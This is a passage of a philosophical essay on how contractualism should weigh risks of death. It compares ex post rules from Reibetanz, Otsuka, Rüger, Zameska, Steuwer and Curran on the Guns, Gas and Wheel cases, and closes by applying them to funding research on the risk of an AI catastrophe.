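Reibetanz argued that the unlucky labourer in the minefield has a full complaint because we know that someone will be harmed and lack only his name. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, quotes the rule she drew from this. If we know that a principle will affect someone in a certain way, that person has a complaint based on the full size of the harm, even if we cannot tell who it is. If we do not know whether it will affect anyone in that way, each individual has a complaint "based upon his expected harms and benefits".

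Steuwer sums up her position by saying that we may not anticipate the eventual victim's complaint unless the harm is guaranteed. This is accurate, but it could suggest that an uncertain harm gives nobody a complaint. On her view, everyone exposed to an uncertain harm has a complaint, and its strength is measured ex ante, by that person's own chance of suffering.

On the scale where death gives a complaint of 10 and Bob's leg gives one of 2, each Californian in Guns has a complaint of 10 divided by forty million, or 0.00000025. There is a 63 percent chance that somebody will die, but the government does not know that anybody will, so it may use the guns and spare Bob's leg. The figures and the verdict are the same in Gas. Bob's complaint competes with a complaint of 10 only in Wheel, where the ball is sure to kill someone. Her rule therefore treats Wheel differently from the other two cases,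 and the correlation that distinguishes Guns from Gas does not affect its verdicts.

Steuwer objects that the verdict on an act should not depend so heavily on whether a harm is guaranteed, because a remote possibility that everyone would ordinarily ignore could then reverse it. Suppose we can toss a coin that will benefit A and harm B if it lands heads, and do the reverse if it lands tails. Someone is certain to lose, so an ex post theorist may have to forbid the toss even when it is in both people's interests beforehand. But a coin can also land on its edge. If nobody is harmed when it does, the harm is no longer guaranteed, and under Reibetanz's rule we should go by each person's prospects and toss the coin.

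The change is just as abrupt in Wheel. Suppose the ball has a one in a billion chance of jamming and killing nobody. On her rule the strongest complaint in California falls from 10 to 0.00000025, and the government may now spin the wheel. Rüger makes the same point about a villain who loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver and fires once at each of six people. One of them is sure to die unless the gun misfires, which any gun might do. He adds that we can hardly ever be entirely certain of a future event, so a rule that allows full complaints only against harms that are certain may never allow one outside philosophers' examples.

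Reibetanz might reply that knowing something does not require a probability of exactly 1. We know that Vaccine 2 will kill some children, although it might kill none. Jammed wheels and misfiring guns would then make no difference, but the rule would need a threshold. If we put it at 99 percent, independent risks of one in forty million each would reach it in a population of about 184 million. Adding a few residents to a population just below that size would raise the strongest complaint from one forty-millionth of a complaint against death to a full one, while making almost no difference to the chance that somebody dies.

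With such a threshold, her rule also becomes lenient in some cases. If Vaccine 1 is the alternative, the rule forbids Vaccine 2, because at least one child will almost certainly die. But it permits the single batch, which puts each child at the same risk as Vaccine 2 and will probably kill none of them.

The objection does not affect her argument about the labourer. That argument supports a full complaint when we know there will be a victim but not who it will be. In Guns, we also do not know whether there will be a victim, so some discount seems reasonable. But the argument does not explain why, once the harm is slightly uncertain, the discount should suddenly depend on each individual's chance of being the victim.

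### The chance that someone is harmed

Under Otsuka's rule, we discount a complaint by the chance that someone or other will suffer the harm, so a complaint does not require certainty that someone will. If the ball in Wheel has a one in a billion chance of jamming, the complaint against the wheel falls from 10 to 9.99999999, which is as small a change as one would expect. Likewise, the possibility that a coin will land on its edge weakens the loser's complaint very slightly but does not turn it into a different kind of complaint.

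For Guns and Gas, Otsuka's rule gives the same complaints as the worst-off place in Steuwer's ranking, 6.3 and 0.00000025, so the government may release the gas but may not use the guns. Unlike Reibetanz's rule, it makes the verdict depend on correlation.

Rüger accepts the basic idea but thinks it needs two amendments. One concerns acts that might do any of several different harms. Suppose a treatment is certain to leave exactly one patient with one of a hundred disabilities, all equally likely and each a loss of 5. If blindness is one of them, the chance that someone goes blind is only 1 in 100, so the complaint against blindness is 0.05, as is the complaint against each of the other ninety-nine. Looking at each harm separately hides the certainty that somebody will lose 5.

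Rüger's remedy is to take the strongest complaint in each outcome, multiply it by that outcome's probability, and add up the results. He calls the total the expected strongest complaint. For the treatment it is 5, as it should be. If an act will either kill one person or cause one person to lose a leg, with equal probability, the total is half of 10 plus half of 2, or 6. Rüger holds that we may choose an option if the expected strongest complaint against it is no greater than that against the alternative. Guns and Gas involve only one kind of harm, so his figures for them are still 6.3 and 0.00000025.

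The other amendment concerns the number of victims. Otsuka also holds that the moral difference between no deaths and one is the same as between one death and two, or between any number and the next. If so, the chances of a second, a third and every further death in Guns count as well as the 63 percent chance of a first. Together they come to one expected death, and Otsuka concludes that in such cases only the expected number of people who would suffer the harm matters. On this reading the complaint against the guns is 10, the same as in Wheel.

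The expected number of deaths in Gas is also one, so the complaint there is 10 again. Rüger thinks a contractualist cannot accept this. In his example, one person will lose a leg unless we expose a million others to a shared one-in-a-million risk of death. No outcome contains exactly one death. To give the million a full complaint against death, we have to add together a million tiny complaints from different people. Rüger concludes that we should save the leg. He admits, however, that his objection counts only against using Otsuka's rule in a theory that bans aggregation, and that Otsuka may not intend to use it in one.

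It is also unclear whether Otsuka would apply the expected number to a case like Gas. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, notes that none of the cases Otsuka discusses involves only a small chance that anyone will be harmed. In his summary of his chapter, Otsuka says that not knowing the number or identity of the victims does not undermine the case for preventing the greatest expected harm. This fits the wider reading but does not settle the question. Otsuka's rule is lenient if we count only the chance that someone dies. Counting expected deaths would remove that leniency, but Otsuka would then have to explain why forty million small complaints about gas may be combined when the football viewers' small complaints may not.

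### Waiting for the outcome

"Ex post" means "after the event", which suggests a simpler rule that people have a complaint if and only if the harm happens to them. The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell raised this possibility in the comments under *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses Curran's paper on catastrophic risk. He was puzzled that Curran spoke of probabilities at all. Since the AI catastrophe in her example would kill all hundred million people or none, he asked, shouldn't the ex post verdict depend on which happens?

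Curran replied that all hundred million people have a complaint because there is a possible outcome in which they die, but that we must discount their complaints because that outcome is unlikely. In her example, curing someone's horrid migraine creates a 1 in 100 billion chance of killing a bystander. Without discounting the bystander's complaint, we would weigh a migraine against a death and have to leave the migraine untreated.

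This explains why a complaint about a possible death should be weak, but Chappell wanted to know why a death that never happens should give rise to a complaint at all. He guessed that the aim was a theory that could guide action, since otherwise nobody could know what complaints there were until afterwards. Curran confirmed this. Philosophers developed ex post views as an alternative to ex ante ways of deciding under risk. Since waiting for the outcome doesn't help anyone decide, it helps to consider how we could justify ourselves in each possible outcome. She granted that the name "ex post" is misleading.

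Rüger, who calls the rule "the actualist ex post approach", rejects it for the same reason. Under this rule, Guns carries a 37 percent chance that nobody will have a complaint against the government and a 63 percent chance that at least one person will have a full complaint. In Gas, there will almost certainly be no complaints, but there is a small chance of forty million. The government can't use these possible complaints to decide what to do unless it weighs them by their probabilities, and by doing so it adopts a rule like Otsuka's or Rüger's.

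The rule has a problem even after the event. If the government spares California, Bob loses his leg, and whether he has been wronged depends on what the guns would have done if the government had fired them. Steuwer points out that, on most standard accounts, there is no fact about how a truly random process would have turned out if somebody had started it. So we can learn afterwards whether the guns killed anyone if the government used them, but not whether it was right if it chose not to use them.

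One could keep the rule only for determining who has a grievance or is owed compensation, and use a different rule to decide what to do beforehand. That division seems sensible, but it doesn't answer the question about Guns and Gas.

### A gun and a box

Zameska asks instead whether there is anyone to whom we owe a justification. He calls a standpoint definite if we know that at least one actual person occupies it, and indefinite if it may be empty. He argues that contractualists should give priority to definite standpoints, even when the expected number of deaths is the same on both sides. They must therefore reject equal treatment for equal statistical loss, the principle that such cases should be treated alike however the deaths are spread over possible outcomes.

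Zameska's argument uses a forced choice between two cases. In Gun, you would pull the trigger once on a revolver pointed at a person in front of you. One of its six chambers holds a bullet, and someone has already spun the cylinder. In Box, you would press a button that destroys an opaque box and anyone in it, and there is a one in six chance that somebody is inside. Either way, the expected number of deaths is one sixth. Zameska thinks you must destroy the box, though it might seem fair to toss a coin.

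He considers what the box might contain. In one case out of six it is full. Then there is a real person on each side who can object "I will die". The choice is tragic, but whichever you choose, you can justify yourself to both.

In the other five cases the box is empty, so pressing the button wrongs nobody. But if you shoot, you would have to justify this to the person facing the revolver by appealing to the interests of a person in the box who does not exist. You could say that the reason has force although it is nobody's reason, but contractualism accepts only the reasons of individuals. Or you could say that you owe something to the standpoint itself, but that would mean having a moral relationship with an empty position. Zameska, who takes this dilemma from the philosopher Gibb, finds both answers unacceptable. The person you shot at could reasonably reject what you did.

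Destroying the box is therefore justifiable in all six cases, and shooting in only one. Zameska distinguishes the risk of a bad outcome, which both options carry, from the risk of acting unjustifiably, which arises only if you shoot. A contractualist should avoid the risk of acting unjustifiably if all else is equal.

The weak point is the case where the box is full. The person inside will certainly die if you press the button, whereas the person facing the revolver has a five-in-six chance of surviving the shot. If you knew the box was full, you would surely take the shot. Zameska treats the two complaints as equal because he defines ex post contractualism as a view that never discounts a burden for being improbable.

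It helps to count the chambers as well as the possible contents of the box, which gives thirty-six equally likely combinations:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet in the firing chamber | 1 combination: either choice kills | 5 combinations: only shooting kills |
| Firing chamber empty | 5 combinations: only the button kills | 25 combinations: neither choice kills |

The two options are symmetrical in deaths. Zameska can prefer the box only because the person facing the revolver has a full complaint even when the chamber is empty. Rüger describes a view of this kind, on which a 10 percent risk of being killed gives as strong a complaint as certain death, as naive and "obviously implausible". In 2020 he knew of nobody who defended it. Anyone who agrees with him can accept what Zameska says about empty standpoints and still find no reason to prefer either the revolver or the box.

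### Objections and a proposed discount

Zameska argues that the distinction between definite and indefinite standpoints is different from the familiar one between a truly random process and mere ignorance, because Gun and Box do not differ in that respect. The position of the bullet and the contents of the box were both open at some earlier time, and both are settled by the time you choose.

Another candidate is the difference between doomed victims, whose fate is already fixed, and luckless ones, who have a real chance of escape. Zameska therefore imagines the revolver wired to a quantum randomizer that gives it a one in six chance of firing. Its target is now luckless, but we still know that the target exists, so on his account the priority remains. He also denies that he is only objecting to risks concentrated on one person. Given a choice between a large risk to one person who may not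 exist and small risks to many people who do exist, he would impose the large risk.

He then considers a more worrying case, in which the box has a one in six chance of holding a hundred people. The expected number of deaths is about 16.7 if you destroy the box and still one sixth if you shoot, but his argument seems to require destroying the box. Zameska answers that equal treatment for equal statistical loss does not apply here, because the expected losses are unequal. He attributes the result to contractualism's ban on aggregation, which causes similar problems in cases without risk, and he mentions tie-breakers and weighted lotteries as possible remedies. He accepts that readers who find the result intolerable may take it as an argument against contractualism.

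That answer protects his criticism of equal treatment, but he may not be able to use the remedies. If a definite standpoint has priority over an indefinite one, the two are not tied, so Scanlon's tie-breaker does not apply and the hundred gain nothing from their numbers.

A further objection is that contractualists care about whether an act could be justified, so a hypothetical person in the box might be enough. Zameska replies that this would force us to weigh the interests of someone we knew did not exist equally with those of someone who did. What matters is whether we could justify ourselves to actual people, even if no conversation ever takes place. (He also defends his argument against the charge that it works only for single acts and not for general principles.)

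So far the argument covers only harms of equal size. For unequal harms, Zameska suggests discounting a complaint only by the chance that its standpoint is occupied. The person facing the revolver would have the full complaint against death, 10, while the person who may be in the box would have one sixth of that, or about 1.7. If sparing the box meant that a real person lost a leg, that person's complaint, at 2, would be slightly stronger. If it meant that a real person caught pneumonia, a loss of 1, the person who may be in the box would have the stronger complaint. Zameska leaves the proposal undeveloped and admits that outside thought experiments we seldom have a figure for the chance that a standpoint is occupied.

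### Are the people exposed to a risk definite?

Zameska does not apply his account to hazards like Guns and Gas, but it seems to imply that correlation cannot weaken the complaints of the forty million Californians. They already exist, and we know that each of them stands in front of a gun, much like the person in Gun, whether the guns fire independently or all together. Each is equally exposed to the gas. Their standpoints are therefore definite in both cases, so his discount does not apply and each of them has a complaint of 10. Correlation affects how many of them may die together, but not whether they exist. Someone who may never be born, by contrast, is in the same position as the person who may be in the box.

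The inference depends on how we describe a standpoint. Forty million people certainly occupy the standpoint of "a Californian exposed to the gas", but there is only a one in forty million chance that anyone occupies the standpoint of "a Californian killed by the gas". If we discount the second standpoint by the chance that someone occupies it, we are discounting by the chance that someone dies, as Otsuka does.

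Zameska seems to use both descriptions. In Gun he must mean the person exposed to the shot, because the standpoint of a person killed by it has only a one in six chance of being occupied, the same as the standpoint in Box. But he also uses his distinction to explain why we might rescue a trapped miner instead of paying for safety measures that would save unidentified miners in future. There he says that philosophers usually stipulate that the future deaths will occur, which guarantees that someone will occupy the standpoint. If someone has to die for the standpoint to be occupied, he is describing miners by the harm they suffer. The inference about Guns and Gas uses the description that his main argument relies on.

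On that understanding, the rules give the following strengths to the strongest complaint in California, to compare with Bob's complaint of 2.

| Rule | Guns | Gas | May the government spare Bob's leg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reibetanz: full complaint only if someone is certain to be harmed | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | Yes in both |
| Otsuka: chance that someone is harmed | 6.3 | 0.00000025 | Only by using the gas |
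| Otsuka: expected number harmed | 10 | 10 | No in both |
| Complaint only if the harm occurs | 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 | No answer beforehand |
| Zameska: chance that the standpoint is occupied | 10 | 10 | No in both |

Zameska's rule avoids leniency without adding different people's complaints together, which the expected-number version of Otsuka's rule cannot do. But it gives any risk of death to an existing person the full weight of a death, however small the risk. If the bystander in Curran's example is a real person, a 1 in 100 billion chance of killing them gives them a complaint of 10, and the rule requires us to leave the migraine untreated. For the same reason, it would forbid calling an ambulance or cooking with gas, unless refraining also put someone's life at risk.

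A hazard that could take someone's leg could usually kill them too. The hazard over Florida must have some minute chance of killing Bob, and if so he too has a complaint of 10. The government then faces equal complaints whatever it does, so comparing them gives it no guidance. The same thing happens if you must fire one of two revolvers, each aimed at a different person, and one holds a single bullet while the other holds five. Both people certainly exist, so neither complaint is discounted, and the rule provides no reason to choose the revolver with one bullet.

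The natural repair is to discount complaints for the chance of harm as well as for the chance that the person exists. Zameska mentions combining the two as a way to use his idea within ex ante contractualism. This would favour the revolver with one bullet and let us treat the migraine, but it would also return every Californian's complaint to 0.00000025, in both Guns and Gas.

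## Should equal numbers of expected deaths count equally?

Wheel and Gas each have one expected death. Yet if we discount complaints by the chance that someone dies, the government may release the gas to save Bob Johnson's leg but may not spin the wheel. Steuwer thinks this result is awkward for ex post contractualists, who have reasons of their own to treat the two hazards alike. He argues that they cannot do so without adding up complaints in a way that would justify leaving Jones under the equipment in the Transmitter Room.

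### Steuwer's dilemma

In steps, and with the complaints measured on Rüger's scale, the argument runs like this:

1. We should discount each ranked complaint by the chance that the person in that place escapes harm (ex post discounting).
2. In Gas, the person in every place is almost certain to escape harm, so no complaint in California is stronger than 0.00000025, while Bob's is 2.
3. Complaints that are trivial beside a serious one cannot outweigh it, however many people have them.
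4. So the government may release the gas to save Bob's leg.
5. We should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected number of deaths and differ only in how the deaths are spread over possible outcomes (equal treatment for equal statistical loss).
6. Wheel and Gas have the same expected number of deaths and differ only in that way.
7. The government may not spin the wheel to save Bob's leg.
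8. So it may not release the gas to save Bob's leg.

Steps 4 and 8 contradict each other. Steps 2 and 6 only describe the cases, so an ex post theorist has to give up discounting, the limit on adding trivial complaints, equal treatment, or the ban on the wheel. Without discounting, we would not be allowed to cure a migraine if doing so exposed a bystander to a 1 in 100 billion risk. Permitting the wheel would mean letting someone die for the sake of a stranger's leg merely because nobody knows who will die, which is what ex post theorists criticize their opponents for. So they have to give up either equal treatment or the limit on adding trivial complaints.

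Steuwer does not claim that his own objective ex ante view satisfies equal treatment. It forbids the dust and permits the wheel, although each kills exactly one Californian. He uses the dilemma to test what his opponents can consistently believe.

### Does a second death add less than the first?

The case for equal treatment starts from the victim, whose death is just as bad for her whether she dies alone or with everyone else in her town. Steuwer and Otsuka both infer that each further death should count as much as the first. Two deaths are then twice as hard to justify as one, so a chance of two deaths instead of one is offset by an equal chance of none.

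The philosopher Victor Tadros disagrees. He compares an option that is certain to kill exactly one person with a gamble that has a 25 percent chance of killing nobody, a 50 percent chance of killing one person and a 25 percent chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is one under both options, and each person's own risk is also the same.

Tadros would choose the gamble. He denies that two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one, because two people who die do not form a larger being that suffers a double loss. He concludes that we have a special reason to avoid an option under which harm will definitely occur. Steuwer replies that respect for separate persons requires us to consider each person's loss on its own. If a second death adds less than the first, somebody's death counts for less because another person died too.

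Rüger discusses a case with the same numbers. Ann and one other person each face a 50 percent risk of death, and we can arrange either that exactly one of them dies or that their risks are independent. He finds Tadros's argument very speculative, but he also prefers the independent risks, because then there is only a 75 percent chance that anyone will have a complaint about death. His measure, the expected strongest complaint, is 10 if exactly one person dies and 7.5 if the risks are independent. It would be 5 if the two people shared a single 50 percent risk, so that both died or neither did.

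Now suppose that the risks are independent and both people die. In Steuwer's ranking, an arbitrary rule has to put one of them first, and alphabetical order would put Ann first. Her death then counts towards the strongest complaint and the other person's does not, although his would have counted in full if she had survived. He can protest that his death is no less bad because she died too. Since he speaks only for himself, a contractualist can't dismiss the protest as an attempt to pool complaints.

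Rüger's version of the ex post view can answer this objection because it considers only the strongest complaint in each outcome, so it does not have to rank people who fare equally badly. When both people die, each has a complaint of 10. The act is as hard to justify to the man as if he had died alone, but his death does not make it harder to justify to Ann. His death may be as bad for him as hers is for her, but two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one only if we add the two complaints. Contractualists don't add complaints even when nothing is uncertain, which is why they need a tie-breaker for the swimmers on the two rocks. Steuwer is right about how bad a death is for its victim, but it follows that equal numbers of expected deaths count equally only if we already allow some aggregation.

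Tadros claims more than he needs. A special reason to avoid certain harm would disappear if there were any chance of the roulette ball jamming. His verdict requires only that each death after the first in an outcome counts for less than the first. If each later death counts for a fraction w of the first, his gamble counts for 0.75 + 0.25w of a certain death, which is less than 1 whenever w is less than 1. In Gas, where nobody can die unless all forty million do, the result is almost exactly w. Multiplying by 10 puts these figures on Rüger's scale, where they are weighed against Bob's 2.

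| Weight of each death after the first | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal treatment) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 1/5 | 10 | 7.1 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 0 (strongest complaint only) | 10 | 6.3 | 0.00000025 |

A modest departure from equal treatment therefore doesn't make a view lenient. Someone who thinks each death after the first counts half as much must still forbid the gas. They could permit it only if that weight were below about a fifth. Theorists who compare complaints strictly one at a time set the weight at zero. Anyone who sets it above zero is adding up different people's complaints, although all of them are complaints about death. Some ex post theorists might accept adding up these complaints if they could still protect Jones from the football audience.

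### Multiplying a complaint by the number who share it

One way to combine complaints about the gas is to keep each complaint individual but let numbers affect its strength. A reviewer suggested this to Steuwer, who finds the underlying idea in a paper by Scanlon, where numbers help determine whether it is reasonable to reject a principle. Steuwer also mentions an earlier suggestion by Véronique Munoz-Dardé that what people can reasonably demand of others is limited, so the person with the strongest complaint cannot always insist on it.

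Under this proposal, we discount each ranked complaint as before and then multiply it by the number of people in the ranking who are equally affected. In Gas, each of the forty million complaints of 0.00000025 becomes a complaint of 10. Bob's complaint is only 2, so he could not reasonably insist on keeping his leg.

Steuwer objects that the same multiplication defeats Jones's complaint. If it is a million times as strong as a viewer's, any audience of more than a million outweighs it. The defender has to explain why, with so many people against each of them, Bob is unreasonable to insist on his complaint but Jones is not. The objection seems decisive, because nothing in the proposal distinguishes the two.

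The proposal does not even secure equal treatment. In Guns, no two places in the ranking have the same complaint, so there is nothing to multiply, and the strongest complaint stays at 6.3, compared with 10 in Wheel and Gas. The result for Gas also depends on the victims' complaints being exactly equal. If the gas would cause each victim a slightly different amount of pain, the multiplier would drop from forty million to one, and the government could release the gas. We could avoid this by counting complaints that are nearly equal, but then we would be adding up complaints of similar strength. The football viewers' complaints are also of similar strength, so we would have to add those up too.

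### Are small risks of death different in kind?

Another repair is a form of partial aggregation in which relevance depends on the kind of harm rather than on the strength of the complaint after discounting. A viewer complains of annoyance, while a Californian exposed to the gas complains of a risk of death, and death is serious even when it is very unlikely. Perhaps annoyance is never relevant to Jones's agony, but a risk of death is always relevant to the loss of a leg. We could then add the forty million complaints about the gas to get 10, forbid the gas, and still rescue Jones.

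Steuwer makes three objections to this repair. The first is that the ex ante theorist can use it too. If risks of one in forty million are not trivial, an ex ante theorist can add them up and forbid the wheel without appealing to ranked complaints. He concludes that the repair removes a main reason for adopting the ex post view.

He could have put this more strongly. Ranked and individual complaints always have the same total, so the two theories must agree on how strong the case against a hazard is once we add all the complaints about death on each side. The objection succeeds as a point about the rivalry between the theories. But it gives no reason to think that the repair is false, and someone who cared only about forbidding both the wheel and the gas might be happy to reach that result either way.

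His next objection is that the repair does not produce equal treatment. Suppose that missing fifteen minutes of a World Cup match gives someone exactly as strong a complaint as a one in forty million risk of death. If two people face the risk and a third would miss the football, we should protect the two. Likewise, we should spare a million people from missing the football rather than remove the risk from one person, since otherwise we would give tiny risks far too much importance. So complaints about football and tiny risks can be added up and weighed against each other.

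Now suppose forty million people face the risk, so one death is expected, and fifty million viewers would miss the football. The viewers' complaints have the larger total, so we keep the broadcast going. But if one identified person would die, as in a more severe version of Jones's accident, no number of viewers could outweigh that person's complaint. Under the repaired theory, a statistical death therefore counts differently from the death of an identified person.

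The same difference arises between Wheel and Gas. On the repaired ex post view, the government may not spin the wheel to keep a football match on the air, because the worst-off Californian has a full complaint against death, but it may release the gas for that purpose if the audience is large enough. The repair is hardly an improvement, because it forbids releasing the gas when the alternative is one lost leg but permits it when the alternative is a great many slight disappointments.

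A defender could refuse to let any number of viewers outweigh even one tiny risk of death. Broadcasters would then have to cancel a match if showing it gave a single technician a one in forty million risk of being electrocuted. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, finds it plausible that we may expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's headache. In his case the person at risk also gets the benefit, which makes the trade easier to accept, but the case still suggests that a risk of death can be small enough to be weighed against a minor pain. Steuwer's objection succeeds, at least against anyone who adopts the repair to save equal treatment.

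Dougherty worries that this judgement conflicts with our belief that it is wrong to cure many people's headaches instead of saving someone's life. If we keep taking the tiny risk, one person after another, somebody will probably die so that others can be free of headaches. The conflict depends on the risks being largely independent. If all the pills come from one batch, which is almost certainly harmless but would otherwise kill everyone who takes it, giving out more pills does not make it more likely that someone will die.

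Steuwer's remaining objection adapts a case from Frances Kamm. We can save only one of two people, and saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. Steuwer replaces the sore throat with a tiny risk of death. Only one of the two patients needs an ambulance, which has a minute chance of killing somebody on the way. If small risks of death are always relevant, we must save the patient who does not need the ambulance, and it would be wrong even to toss a coin.

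This objection depends more on intuition than the others, and some people may not mind breaking a tie in this way. A defender might also say that a tiny risk of death is relevant to a lost leg but not to a death, just as a sore throat might be relevant to a migraine but not to a death. That position seems hard to support. If relevance depends on the kind of harm, a risk of death should be relevant to a death above all. If it depends on strength, a complaint of 0.00000025 is as trivial compared with Bob's 2 as it is compared with 10. The objection leaves the defender without a good account of relevance, though it does not refute the repair.

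Curran tests relevance by asking whether people may refuse to bear a burden to spare someone else a greater one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road. He can't see any traffic, but there is a very small chance that a vehicle will appear and kill him as he crosses. Most people would think it wrong of him not to help. His complaint about the risk is therefore irrelevant to the child's, even though both concern death. The test gives a similar answer in Gas if, as Steuwer believes, each Californian would have to accept a one in forty million risk to save Bob's leg.

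Curran also considers the objection that we should first decide which complaints are relevant, treating each possible death as if it were certain, and discount them only afterwards. All forty million complaints about the gas would then count as relevant, and we could add them up. She replies with the case of a proposed flight path over a small island, where there is a slight chance that a plane will crash and kill an inhabitant. When we decide on relevance, the islander has a full complaint against death, which makes every passenger's complaint about a longer journey irrelevant. The passengers' complaints are excluded before we discount anything, so the flight path is forbidden, which is the kind of result discounting was supposed to prevent.

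Steuwer concludes that complaints of equal strength must be equally relevant, whatever they are about. He allows that complaints may be combined when they are strong enough, but those in Gas are far too weak. An ex post contractualist should therefore permit the gas and give up equal treatment.

Steuwer thinks this has two drawbacks. The first is that the chance of a first victim now has more weight than the chance of any further victim. As the swimmers example shows, contractualists who compare complaints one at a time already accept something similar when there is no risk. The second drawback seems more serious. Ex post theorists accuse their opponents of caring less about statistical victims than about people they can name. Yet ex post theorists would themselves forbid the gas if we knew it would kill one particular Californian, and permit it when the whole state shares the same expected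 loss. Steuwer says that the two sides then differ only in how far they are biased against statistical lives. An ex post theorist can answer that she gives an unnamed victim full weight whenever there is sure to be one. But she can't say that the expected loss of a life always matters equally, and some readers will have been drawn to her view because they thought it implied this.

### Does it matter what we really expect?

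Curran gives the most direct defence of unequal treatment among the responses to Steuwer. She holds that "mathematical expectations are not normatively significant in and of themselves". An expected number of deaths is useful when it matches what is likely to happen. It does so in Wheel, and very nearly does so in a large population facing independent risks. It is misleading in Gas, because no possible outcome involves close to one death.

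She connects this to what we can say to the people who lose out, which matters to a contractualist. If the government refuses to spin the wheel, it can truthfully tell Bob that he is losing his leg because somebody would otherwise have died. If it refuses to release the gas, it has to admit that in all likelihood nobody would have died and he is losing his leg for nothing. Curran thinks we cannot aggregate the complaints about the gas without such a justification, since we don't expect any real person to suffer the harm that their sum represents.

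This partly explains, in terms Bob could understand, why the average number of deaths might matter in one case and not in the other. But it leaves two difficulties.

One question is what it takes to expect a death. If it means thinking a death more likely than not, the verdict on hazards like Guns will change suddenly when the population reaches a certain size. A threshold caused the same problem for Reibetanz. If expectation comes in degrees instead, we are back to weighting the complaint by the chance that somebody dies. We wanted to explain that rule's verdict on Gas, and this reading only restates the rule.

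The other difficulty appears when we compare Gas with a hazard that has a one in forty million chance of killing a single person. In both cases we can be almost sure that nobody will die. If that is what matters, the two hazards should be equally easy to justify, even though Gas could kill everyone in California. Curran's point about expectations shows how Gas differs from Wheel, but it doesn't show why forty million possible deaths should count for no more than one. The government could truthfully tell Bob that it took his leg to protect everyone in California from a very small risk of dying together, and he might even accept that. A contractualist who thinks he could reasonably reject it must appeal to the ban on aggregation to explain why, and that explanation doesn't depend on a claim about expectations.

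Zameska's different ground for rejecting equal treatment, that some standpoints may be empty, gives no reason to distinguish the wheel from the gas.

Rüger replied to Steuwer's case in 2020, while it was still in manuscript. He accepts unequal treatment as a consequence of not adding complaints, but he also has a general argument for the ex post view that gives different results for the wheel and the gas. It uses a principle he calls weak stochastic dominance: if we ought to prefer every possible outcome of one option to every possible outcome of another, we ought to choose the first option, even before we know which outcomes will occur. Whoever the ball in Wheel hits, a contractualist would prefer that Bob had lost his leg. Since the government knows this before the spin, it should choose the loss of Bob's leg without knowing who the victim would be.

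The principle does not apply in this way to Gas, because the most likely outcome by far is that the gas harms nobody, which is better than Bob's losing his leg. It therefore gives a reason to forbid the wheel but not the gas, without relying on a threshold or an idea of what we can reasonably expect. But it doesn't apply to Guns either, because the guns may all fail to fire. Even in Wheel, it stops applying if the ball has any chance of jamming, and Rüger admits that he would have to strengthen it slightly to cover remote possibilities. The principle also doesn't show that the gas is permissible, since a utilitarian who goes by expected deaths can satisfy it in Wheel and still forbid the gas.

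Rüger traces the intuitive appeal of such verdicts to aggregation, observing that the ex post and ex ante views each seem right in cases where they agree with a theory that adds up everyone's complaints. The totals are 10 against 2 in both Wheel and Gas, but the ex post verdict matches them in Wheel and goes against them in Gas. Rüger suspects that both views will have to accept at least limited aggregation to avoid their worst results. In Gas, limited aggregation would not be enough if a complaint's relevance depends on its strength after discounting.

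## What follows for the risk of an AI catastrophe to people now alive?

In Gas, the government risks forty million lives to save one leg. People who give money to make AI safer face a harder choice, because the same money could save lives elsewhere. In Curran's example, a hundred million people share a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe. A philanthropist called Arthur can either fund research that would halve the risk or pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without his help and almost certainly recover with it.

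Curran devised the case as a model of longtermist giving, which aims to benefit people in the very far future. But the people in it are alive now, and the catastrophe would happen within their lifetimes, so the case applies just as well to the present generation.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

The research would save fifty lives in expectation and the treatment would save ten. On Rüger's scale, each patient has a complaint of almost 10 if Arthur funds the research. If he funds the treatment, each of the hundred million has a complaint of only 0.000005, for being left with an extra five-in-ten-million risk of death. Each patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as anyone's on the other side, so Arthur must treat the patients. Ex ante and ex post contractualists agree on this because the hundred million would either all survive or all die.

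He would have to treat them even if the research halved the same risk for all eight billion people on Earth and saved 4,000 lives in expectation, because adding people to a shared risk doesn't strengthen anyone's complaint.

The two versions of contractualism disagree when the hundred million risks are independent. Each person's complaint is still 0.000005, so an ex ante contractualist still treats the patients. An ex post contractualist asks how much the research would change the prospects of each place in the ranking. About a hundred people will die without the research, and about fifty with it.

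| Place in the ranking | Chance of death without the research | Chance of death with it | Complaint in favour of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.0003 |
| 50th | over 99.99% | 52% | 4.8 |
| 75th | 99.6% | 0.06% | 9.95 |
| 100th | 51% | practically 0 | 5.1 |
| 125th | 0.9% | practically 0 | 0.09 |

The 28 places from the 60th to the 87th each have a complaint above 9. If we treat these complaints as equal to those of the ten patients, Scanlon's tie-breaker favours the research. Curran in effect treats them as equal when she speaks of fifty complaints against death. But the strongest complaint for the research, at the 73rd place, is about 9.97. If the treatment is 99.9 percent certain to work, each patient has a complaint of 9.99, so a contractualist who let any difference in strength decide would treat the patients here too.

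### Are the hundred million complaints relevant?

Curran thinks partial aggregation does not help justify Arthur's funding the research when the risk is shared, because a partial aggregationist may add up only relevant complaints, and the hundred million complaints are not relevant. If they were, they would add up to 500, compared with only about 100 for the patients' complaints.

She relies on what she calls the sacrifice test, which also underlies her example of Harry and the choking child. Under this test, a complaint is relevant to a stronger one only if you may refuse the smaller burden when bearing it would spare someone else the greater one. The idea comes from Alex Voorhoeve, who holds that each of us may give our own interests limited extra weight. For example, you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so you may not ask a rescuer to cure your headache instead of saving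 the stranger.

Harry's very small risk of death fails this test, and so do the hundred million complaints. A rescuer may not leave a patient to die because the rescue would raise the rescuer's own risk of dying in a catastrophe by five in ten million. Curran adds that Arthur would disrespect the patients by adding up these complaints, because he could not tell them that he expected to save anyone by letting them die.

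Steuwer doubts this approach more generally. He argues that attempts to base limited aggregation on ex post claims lead to a dilemma, and that ex post limited aggregation is still far from a well-defined theory.

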